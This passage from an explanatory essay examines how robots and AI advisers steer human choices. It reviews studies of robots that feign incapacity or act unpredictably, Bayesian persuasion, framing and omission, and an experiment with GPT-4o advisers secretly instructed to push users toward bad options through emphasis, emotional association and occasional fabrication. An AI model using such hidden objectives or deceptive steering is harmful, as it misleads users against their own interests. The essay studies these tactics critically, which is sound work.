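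People can also trust a robot partially. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) models a driver who meets a self-driving car at an intersection and reads its signals with a level of trust *t* between 0 and 1:

new belief = (1 − *t*) × old belief + *t* × belief after full Bayesian updating

With *t* at 0.5, the single plate would raise the person's estimate from 50% to only about 70%. In the model, trust is known and fixed during the encounter, though a driver who caught the car bluffing would presumably trust it less next time.

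The table-pulling simulation relies on the same kind of inference, but there the person benefited. Losey and Sadigh compared that robot with two others that always pushed towards the goal. Pulling away got the simulated person to take over quickly, so the table finished closer to the goal. The simulated person initially believed that the robot's effort weight was about 0.1, when it actually averaged 5, so the pull moved their belief at least partly towards the truth. Losey and Sadigh still describe the pull as misleading, because it suggested that the robot was uninterested in the goal. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than the two that always pushed.

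In a test of a similar tactic, ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum while a virtual robot also pushed on it. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the person would take over. People did more of the work with the second version, though the pendulum spent less time upright. They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 and 5.05 on a seven-point scale. But when rating whether the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, they gave the first version 5.60 and the second 3.45, even though both had that aim.

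The volunteers misread the robot but felt no more confused. The study is small, but it points to a serious problem with this kind of steering, since people who think they understand a robot have little reason to question it. Losey and Sadigh had the decent aim of stopping robots from doing too much for people in settings such as rehabilitation. A robot could also just say "your turn", but they didn't test that.

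### Robots that hide what they can do

The plate-carrying robot misleads its partner to reduce its own work. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) asked whether a robot should ever withhold information from a partner whose goal it shares completely. In their main example, a person and a robot arm build a tower of blocks. A "capable" robot can lift any block, while a "confused" one can add only the smaller blocks nearby, and the person doesn't know which type they are working with. The robot is *opaque* if the person ends up with the same belief about it whichever type it is, and *transparent* if the person's belief differs by type.

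Opacity can be the best policy for both the person and the robot. In a simplified version, a near block is worth one point and a far block two, and they have five moves. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. From where they start, they can't reach the far block without a capable robot, so committing to it is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while the near block is worth a guaranteed one point. The best plan is for both types of robot to head for the near block.

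This leaves the simulated person certain that the robot is confused, even if it is capable. The definition of opacity requires the final beliefs to match, but not to be accurate.

In further simulations, opacity was more often the best policy when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. A robot has to use moves to reveal its type, and these are wasted if the task ends before the person can use what they have learned. When very few moves were available, opacity was sometimes the better policy even if the simulated person learned as fast as possible.

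Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey then tested this on 43 people. Thirty shared control of a simulated car online, three moves at a time, and scored higher overall with opaque partners. The other 13 built towers with a real robot arm and also scored higher when the robot was opaque. They identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it was opaque, about the rate expected from guessing, and 75% of the time when it was transparent. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

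The scoring probably helped the opaque robot. In the tower task, a pair gained 0.5 points for choosing the same block and lost 0.5 for choosing different ones, but a taller block added only 0.1. The opaque robot chose the same block whatever its type, so people could match it without knowing what it was capable of. The transparent robot had to use its choice of block to reveal its type, whereas a robot that could say "I can only lift the small ones" could have revealed it without using that choice. The experiments therefore show that communicating *through actions* can lose too many points to be worthwhile, which if anything favours words.

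### Shaping habits over many rounds

The merging car described earlier treated every meeting as if it were the first. In a study that Sagheb and colleagues first published in 2023, 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator each met such a car 36 times. It slowed people down at first. By the end, the online drivers were passing it more often and those in the simulator were getting further along the road. They had learned to ignore or avoid it, so in this case people's own reasoning was a fairly good defence against steering.

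A robot that wants to keep its influence has to plan for this learning. The same researchers built a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with people carrying blocks across a room. It chose actions using a score with two parts:

score = progress on the task + λ × the person's uncertainty about what the drone is after

The drone sometimes gave way while the person was still far off, and sometimes only when they were close. Because people couldn't tell which to expect, they more often waited and let it pass. Eleven people each met this drone 25 times, and it spent much less time backing away from them than a predictable drone did.

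In a framework Sagheb and colleagues published in 2025, a robot estimates both a person's current strategy and how that strategy will change in response to the robot. Twenty people drove alongside three simulated cars, meeting each one 60 times. Only the car that planned for their learning kept influencing them, slowing them down on a highway and crossing ahead of them at an intersection. Adding random noise to the movements of a car with an older design didn't have this effect. Drivers found the planning car the hardest to predict and were most likely to say they had changed their driving because of it.

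In 2026, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* also tried to limit the damage to trust. In its scenario, a self-driving car repeatedly merges in front of the same driver and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the driver expects the car to give way. If the estimate goes above 0.7, or if fewer than 60% of the car's last five merges succeeded, the car becomes less predictable. The driver is then less sure of getting through and leaves more room. The car goes back to merging predictably once neither condition holds.

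Thirty people drove against this switching car, an always predictable car and an always unpredictable car, for 20 merges each. Drivers gave the predictable car a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but they increasingly exploited its tendency to give way. The unpredictable car limited this exploitation and was rated 2. The switching car limited it about as well and was rated 3, and people were less comfortable with it than with the predictable car.

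These methods work by keeping the driver from knowing what the car will do. The driver still makes a sensible decision each time, but with information that the car has deliberately made worse. There is some justification for this, because a car that nobody ever lets in isn't much use. The researchers also simulated a car that was assertive but predictable, and found that it influenced the simulated driver no more than a predictably polite one. They concluded that the car's influence depended on its predictability. However, they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

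In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), some language models also learned to influence how other models learned while playing repeated games against them. They exploited opponents that started with different policies, averaging 3.97 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.98 in matching pennies. Both players were AI systems, so this is weak evidence about people, who can get annoyed and stop playing.

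### Actions that give people something to weigh

Robots can use the same inferences to inform people. In *legible motion*, for example, an arm reaching for one of several blocks can exaggerate the curve of its path so that a person nearby can tell early which block it is going for. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey cite earlier work in which robots used movement to express whether they could perform a task, and experiments in which teams did better when the robot's movements revealed its intentions. The exaggeration makes each reach slower. A robot can also use movement to deceive people, by starting towards the wrong block.

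Teaching by example involves a similar trade-off. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an AI that repeatedly helps a person who is learning which features of a decision matter. The AI can give the help that is most valuable now or an informative sequence of help that is worth more once the person has learned from it. The slower the person learns, the more weight the AI must give to future decisions for teaching to be worthwhile. An assistant built only to improve the next decision would therefore have little incentive to teach.

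A legible reach and the single plate both work by changing what the person concludes, so that mechanism can't distinguish informing from misleading. One difference is whether the conclusion is accurate. The arm curves left because it is going left, whereas the robot with one plate could have carried two and gives a false impression of how much it can carry.

It also matters whether an action gives the person a relevant reason for their choice. A legible reach helps the person stay out of the way but gives them no reason to want that block on the tower. Lighting the lamp over the doorway does better because it reveals a step that was already there and would matter to the person whoever switched on the light. With hidden resistance, however, the robot creates the difficulty that the person takes into account.

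The person must also still be able to act on what they learn. Visible demonstration leaves time to turn back. A car that has already cut into the lane lets the driver see the situation accurately but leaves little choice except to brake. The psychiatrist similarly had all the relevant facts but could not act on them. By contrast, the drivers who faced an unpredictable car could choose freely but had little information to guide them.

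A demonstration can be accurate and relevant, leave the choice open, and still be one-sided. Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and they can use what a person sees this way as easily as what the person hears. Suppose the robot at the doorway showed the exit coming into view but quietly took more than its share of the weight during the trial turn. The picture on the screen would be genuine, and the person could still turn back, but they would discover the extra load only after agreeing to carry it.

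## How true statements can steer a listener

An adviser can mislead a listener with true statements, for example by choosing which of two true descriptions of the same fact to give. A robot could mislead in much the same way by secretly taking some of the load during a demonstration that looks honest.

### Two descriptions of one risk

In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky published the classic experiment on this, *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. They asked people to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Some people read the results as survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same results as deaths, and were told that 10 of 100 surgical patients die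 during treatment and no radiation patients do.

Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18% chose radiation over surgery after reading survival rates, and 44% did after reading death rates. This is a framing effect, in which the wording changes people's choices even though the facts stay the same. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. People seem to care more about cutting deaths from 10% to zero than about raising survival from 90% to 100%. An AI medical assistant that favoured surgery could therefore steer patients towards it just by giving them survival rates instead of death rates.

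The doctor in this case hides nothing, since anyone who knows that 90 people live can work out that 10 die. The usual defence is that some frame is unavoidable, because any wording will push some patients one way or the other. But that doesn't justify picking the wording that produces more surgery, and here the doctor could say both that 90 people live and that 10 die. The order of the two numbers may still have a small effect, and the defence seems fair for whatever influence remains.

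Another defence is that patients who respond to the wording are reasoning sensibly. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice of words often carries information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A patient whose doctor talks only about survival might reasonably take this as a hint in favour of surgery. If that's right, the patient's reasoning is better than the experiment suggests, but an adviser who picks a frame for its effect looks worse, because they have made a recommendation without admitting it or giving a reason, which leaves the patient nothing to question.

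### Leaving out what might mislead

Suppose Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to react that way. Everything she does say is true and relevant, and Bob agreed to have the discussion.

The example comes from Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, who argues that Anna wrongs Bob. He defines rational manipulation by five conditions:

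1. The persuader is trying to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. The persuader sincerely believes that the thesis is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of some accurate information that the listener might treat as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

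Breakey thinks that this fails to respect the listener's autonomy in three ways. First, Anna acts without Bob's consent. He presumably wants to decide based on everything he would consider relevant, and her plan works only if he doesn't know about it. Second, she fails to respect him as a thinker, because she has decided that his reasoning is faulty and substituted her own. This also leaves him with a fragile belief. When he comes across the facts, he will have no answer to them, and whatever was wrong with his reasoning will still be wrong. Third, she reduces his control over his life. Any choices he bases on the belief are less his own, and many people value deciding for themselves what to learn and from whom.

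Anna could reply that people tolerate many influences that don't engage their reasoning, such as jingles and perfume. Breakey answers that someone can stop and reconsider a purchase that a jingle inspired. Reconsidering doesn't help Bob, because Anna has interfered with the information he would use to do it. This is a serious problem for the view that advice is more respectful than steering, because a person who has heard only half the reasons will probably reconsider and reach the same conclusion, while a person who notices that their arms are tired can put the table down and think again.

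Whether an omission counts as rational manipulation depends heavily on context. Courts tell jurors that the rules keep certain evidence from them. Voters and shoppers know that politicians and salespeople argue for one side, and people in a shouting match don't expect help from their opponents. A science teacher doesn't have to bring up conspiracy theories. Lack of time is also an excuse. A persuader with two minutes may reasonably use them for the best arguments, but the excuse gets weaker as the conversation goes on. Breakey also allows persuaders to put their strongest points first, so talking about survival instead of deaths isn't rational manipulation in his sense, although he thinks framing may be wrong for other reasons. It is rational manipulation, however, to bury a fact in the small print so that people won't notice it.

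Cases are difficult when people have mixed expectations. Breakey mentions a best friend who sells cars. You might expect the friendship to override the sales job and feel cheated if it didn't. AI assistants can also create mixed expectations. Shoppers can expect a retailer's chatbot to behave like a salesperson, but many people treat a general-purpose assistant more like the friend, and its manner could stay the same if its makers started earning commission. The excuse about time is also weaker for a language model, which can add another sentence almost instantly, although the user still has to read it.

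Whether one-sided advice at the doorway meets the definition depends on why the robot doesn't mention the extra weight. If it thinks the person would overreact, it is rationally manipulating them. If it stays silent because the weight would be a good reason to refuse, the advice fails the fourth condition, but the robot's conduct is worse. Breakey is clear that an argument can fall outside the definition and still be morally wrong.

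The fifth condition seems the most open to challenge. It implies that if everyone came to expect AI advisers to leave things out, the advisers would no longer be manipulating anyone in this sense, even if their advice was no more complete than before. That would be reassuring only if expecting slanted advice was enough to protect people from its influence.

### The prosecutor's test

Economists have a precise example in which telling the truth isn't enough to avoid steering a listener. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and therefore convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor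 chooses what investigation to carry out but must report the result truthfully.

Imagine 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without any investigation, the judge acquits them all. With a perfect test, the judge convicts the 30. The prosecutor can do better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags 3/7 of the innocent ones. There are 70 innocent defendants, so the test flags 30 of them along with the 30 guilty. By Bayes' rule:

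P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict. If the judge might hesitate at exactly 50%, the prosecutor can choose a test that flags very slightly fewer innocent people.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
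| Prosecutor's test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect test would produce. The judge knows exactly how the test works, hears nothing false and makes no reasoning errors, but is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without looking at evidence.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. If the judge reasons correctly, their belief in guilt will vary with the result, but it has to average out to the original 30%. Here it does, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the judge convicts a share *c* of defendants and has to be at least 50% sure of guilt each time, then 0.5 × *c* can't be more than 0.3, so *c* can't be more than 0.6.

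Listeners can get better evidence from a biased adviser by being harder to convince. If the judge needed to be 75% sure, the prosecutor could get at most 40 convictions per 100 defendants (0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4), and only 10 of those convicted would be innocent. But being a more sophisticated listener isn't always an advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model of AI advisers in which better-informed people receive more informative and less politically tilted advice, but greater sophistication can make the communication worse even as it helps people interpret it.

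The same arithmetic applies to an AI that recommends products. Suppose 30 of every 100 products it considers would suit a user, who buys anything with at least an even chance of being suitable. The company sets the rule for when the assistant says "this is a good match". If the rule covers all 30 suitable products and 30 of the others, the user buys 60 products, half of them unsuitable. If buying an unsuitable product is as bad as missing a suitable one, the user would have done just as well by ignoring the assistant and buying nothing. The result would be the same if the company published the rule.

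In practice, most users won't know the rule, which leaves them worse off. The limit of 60 applies only to people who know how often the assistant is wrong. If users took every recommendation at face value, the company could recommend all 100 products. The model also assumes that the company can't quietly change the rule later. That may be more realistic for software than for a human adviser, who has to be trusted to apply the same policy to every customer, but a company can also update its software overnight.

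It is hard to say exactly what, if anything, the prosecutor does wrong. The judge can weigh all the evidence that exists and act on the result, so on a strict reading the prosecutor has respected the judge's reasoning. But the prosecutor controls which evidence comes to exist, much like the man who got himself a hospital bed by arranging things so that the psychiatrist's rules allowed her only one answer. The same theory also applies to actions, as with the self-driving car described earlier that signals to a driver at an intersection, where movements take the place of test results.

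### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a more hopeful argument about advisers who can leave things out but can't lie. They argued that a sceptical listener should treat silence as bad news, and that this forces the adviser to disclose the facts.

Suppose that laptop batteries last from one to ten hours, in whole hours, and that every length is equally common. Sellers can prove the true figure or say nothing. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's battery was average, at 5.5 hours, every seller with six hours or more would speak up. The remaining batteries would last one to five hours, with an average of three, so the sellers with four and five hours would speak up too. The average would then fall to two, and the sellers with three hours would speak up, followed by those with two. Only sellers with one-hour batteries would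 stay silent, so buyers could infer that a silent seller's battery lasts one hour.

One-sided advice would be harmless if listeners always inferred bad news from an adviser's silence. The person at the doorway would notice that the robot had praised the view of the exit and said nothing about the weight, and would conclude that the weight was bad. But the person has to think of the weight first. Bob can't infer anything from Anna's silence about facts he has never heard of. The listener also has to know that the adviser has the information. A language model that doesn't mention a drug's side effect may lack that information, so the listener can't tell it from an adviser that is withholding it.

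Even when people have everything they need to interpret silence, they tend not to be suspicious enough of it. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders could reveal a secret number or stay silent, and they did better when receivers guessed high. When senders stayed silent, receivers consistently guessed too high. Being sceptical of silence doesn't protect anyone from the prosecutor, who reports everything but avoids finding out too much.

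Advice has an advantage over a silent push because the listener can ask questions. A person can ask "What's the worst thing about turning it this way?" even with no idea what the answer might be. The robot then has to mention the weight, lie, or dodge the question in a way that the person may notice. But people are more likely to ask if they suspect that the adviser wants something, and they can correct for a bias only if they know its direction.

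### Advisers with hidden objectives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people consulted AI advisers whose bias they had no way of knowing about. Each of the 233 participants faced three decisions. About half of the participants chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss supplement, and the rest dealt with emotional problems, such as an argument with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three bad ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an adviser based on the language model GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

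The adviser came in three versions. The neutral one had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. The second had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics to choose from. All three could see the user's personality scores.

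| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
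| Emotional problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

The figures for switching to a bad option include people who moved from one bad option to another. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026. According to a blog post about the published version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the biased advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight, and raised the probability by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The Standard's newspaper report *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misstated this as people choosing badly five to eight times more often, which would be a much larger effect. If the share of people choosing badly rises from 50% to 85%, the odds increase more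 than fivefold, but the share less than doubles.

Without prompting, 13.2% of people who discussed purchases with the second adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those who discussed them with the third. Among those who discussed emotional problems, fewer than 10% did so with either adviser.

The list of tactics made no reliable difference to how many people switched. Nonalgorithmic concludes that an objective at odds with the user's interests was enough. That seems a little too strong, because the second adviser was also instructed to steer the user subtly and to keep up an appearance of neutrality. The experiment doesn't show what an adviser would do if it had a commission to earn but no instructions about how to earn it.

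It is also hard to tell how much of the steering depended on omissions and how much on falsehoods, because no version of the adviser had to be truthful. But the participants had already read descriptions of the options, including many of the drawbacks. The fitness tracker the adviser secretly promoted, for example, was cheaper than the good one and had a longer battery life, but it was available only for pre-order and had no reviews. The adviser couldn't hide these drawbacks from people who had just read about them, though it could keep the conversation on the battery. So the experiment is more about emphasis than about withholding facts.

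The third adviser also had to name the tactic behind each reply. For purchases, it labelled 23.1% of its replies as diverting attention from drawbacks and only 3.9% as fabricating information. For emotional problems, the figures were 14.4% and 1.9%. But conversations averaged almost 11 turns, so 3.9% of replies is about 0.4 fabrications per conversation. One invented expert might be enough to sell a fitness tracker, and for purchases there were enough fabrications to explain, in principle, the whole difference from the neutral adviser.

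In conversations about emotional problems, only 1.9% of the adviser's replies were labeled as containing a fabrication, so no more than about a fifth of the conversations could have included one. Yet the share of people who switched to a bad option was almost 29 percentage points higher than with the neutral adviser. If the labels are accurate, at least some people changed their minds without hearing a fabrication. The adviser's most common tactic in these conversations, used in 45.8% of replies, was to associate the bad option with pleasant feelings. An adviser can do that without lying, but it isn't much like giving reasons.

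All the decisions were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money and friendships. A fair number of people with the neutral adviser also switched to bad options, so hidden objectives did not cause every bad switch in the other groups.

### More claims than anyone can check

A much larger set of experiments separates facts from falsehoods somewhat better. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

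One study compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

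People seem to respond to reasons more than to psychological tricks, which looks good for advice, but the models were least accurate when they were most persuasive. On average, 81% of claims passed the researchers' accuracy checks. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to provide information, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Open-source models also became slightly less accurate when the researchers had them send whichever of several possible replies was predicted to be the most persuasive.

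The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict persuasion. They also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. That second test is weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the evidence suggests that making more claims made the models more persuasive and also led them to make more errors.

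If so, the models would probably have been about as persuasive with only true statements. They also argued for one side throughout, so even an accurate conversation would have left the listener with a long list of reasons in one direction. The participants knew they were hearing arguments, could answer back, and could leave after two turns. But they couldn't realistically check 25 claims in a conversation that typically lasted about nine minutes. One of the main advantages of advice was supposed to be that each claim gives the listener something to judge, but a listener who can't keep up has to judge by the overall impression.

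Experiments against human experts suggest that volume is also why AI is so persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charitable donations. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI averaged 294 words and responded almost immediately.

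The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, and its lead over a group of debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Listeners had far less to take in and more than a minute between messages to think about it, but the result doesn't prove that they thought more carefully about the shorter replies.

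## Authority, over-reliance and discounted advice

A listener who can't check every claim has to decide how far to trust the adviser, as most patients do with their doctors. But it matters for the argument whether people judge an AI's advice on its merits, or whether they follow or ignore it for other reasons.

### How much weight advice deserves

Psychologists often study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them somebody else's, and letting them revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

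weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a jar contains 100 sweets, an adviser says 140, and you settle on 120. You have moved halfway towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if you ignored the advice and 1 if you adopted it completely.

The best weight depends on how accurate each party is. If your errors are unrelated to the adviser's, and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate on average (in terms of squared error) is:

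best weight = (your typical error)² ÷ [(your typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

| Your typical error | Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 16.1 |

*Over-reliance* is following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and *discounting* is following it less. A weight of 0.8 is ideal in the top row, but in the bottom row it is over-reliance and leaves you with a larger error than if you had never asked. Someone in the top row who ignores the adviser is discounting, and has an error of 20 instead of 8.9. Even advice from an adviser less accurate than you should get some weight, because its errors partly cancel yours. The benefit is smaller if you and the adviser got your information from the same source.

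We therefore can't infer over-reliance from a weight unless we also know how accurate the adviser was. We also can't tell from it whether the person thought about the advice. One person might move from 100 to 120 after counting a layer of sweets and finding the adviser's method half convincing, while another might make the same move to be polite.

### When deferring is reasonable

Following advice without examining the reasons for it can be sensible. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the best-known account of why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He wrote mainly about authorities that issue orders, such as governments, but much of his account also applies to experts.

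According to Raz, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The normal way to justify its authority over someone is to show that they would probably act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. If so, the directive replaces some of their own reasons rather than adding to them. If a pharmacist recommends a lower dose because of your kidney disease, and you lower it further for the same reason, you count that reason twice.

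This kind of deference is compatible with autonomy because people can use their own reasoning to decide whom to follow and about what. At the doorway, the person carrying the table has their back to the exit for much of the turn, so they would do well to defer to a robot with a good camera about where the exit is. The robot has no such advantage in judging how much the person minds walking backwards. It also fails Raz's condition if it recommends a turn only because the turn suits its designers, since that reason doesn't apply to the person. Raz later added that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Few people, for instance, would want a perfectly reliable algorithm to choose their friends.

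An appeal to authority is improper when the authority doesn't meet these conditions, for example because it knows little about the subject or has a stake in the answer. It can also be improper when someone cites eminent names to make anyone who disagrees seem immodest, which is the use John Locke had in mind when he named this kind of argument *argumentum ad verecundiam*. A chatbot that answered a patient's doubts by mentioning how many medical papers it had read would be doing something similar, even if its diagnosis was right.

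Accepting a recommendation without examining it is not necessarily a failure of reasoning. People's deference would be worrying if it had little to do with how reliable the adviser was.

### Aversion and appreciation

For some years the main worry was that people followed algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. In some studies, the task was to predict MBA students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether their own earnings would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

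Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Participants who had seen the algorithm at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it outperform the human, and this discounting cost them money.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite in six experiments. They gave people the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from people. Participants also relied more on advice they thought was algorithmic when they forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would be attracted to another.

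The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper is about how people treat an algorithm after seeing it err, although other researchers often cite it for how people treat algorithms in general. The studies also measured different things, so someone could move a long way towards an algorithm's estimate in one and still refuse to let their pay depend on it in the other.

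A later meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan summarises, proposes a more general explanation. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Patients may therefore want a human doctor to look at a mole even if an AI system is more accurate, because they feel their own circumstances matter.

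Whether such a preference is reasonable depends on its source. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think algorithms are less able from people who dislike choosing them. People in the first group should change their minds on learning that the algorithm is better, but those in the second need not. Both groups seem to be common. In the surveys for *In Praise of Computation*, people split about equally between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it, but many others did not.

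Aversion can also fade for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks advisers should leave people some control, but a designer could exploit the effect by offering adjustments that barely change the forecasts.

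### What people say and what they do

People's stated opinions of AI advisers poorly predict how much they follow AI advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, conducted with Andreas Kappes, in which 716 people said whether they preferred human or AI advice and then played an investment game for real money. In each round they chose an investment, received advice from one source or the other, and could revise their choice.

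Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Yet they gave the two kinds of advice similar weight, averaging 0.43 per round in the smaller experiment, and the larger one replicated the results. Preferences made little difference unless they were strong, in which case people took more advice from the source they favoured. Musso concluded that different psychological factors drive preferences and advice-taking. We can't tell from the average how people were reasoning, because a weight of 0.43 could mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway towards the advice or that 43% of people copied it and the rest ignored it.

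*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even bigger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 people and real incentives, participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when other participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when people saw partway through how their investments were doing. Good investments can lose money in the short run, so they were apparently judging the advice by luck instead of its merits.

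In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that the banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, but did make customers more likely to follow it. They attribute this largely to the banker acting as a "peripheral cue" that made the advice more emotionally appealing. If so, the banker persuaded these customers largely by being present, rather than by contributing anything to the recommendation.

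Advice can also impress people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with a language model, some with another participant and some with nobody. They were told which kind of adviser they had, but over a third of those who talked to a human didn't believe it.

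| | Language model | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Words from the adviser per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plans | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average split suggested, if any (amount to charity) | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated the language model as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The model gave more facts and was more likely to explain its recommendations. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance, and what people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave.

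There is no correct amount to give to charity, so this result can't show that participants discounted accurate advice. Some may have listened carefully and decided that their original plan reflected their values. The model also didn't push them very hard. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation its average suggestion was almost the same as the human advisers'. It seems to have adapted to what each person already thought. Its instructions were to advise, not to persuade, which may be why the result differs so much from the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised more donations than professional canvassers.

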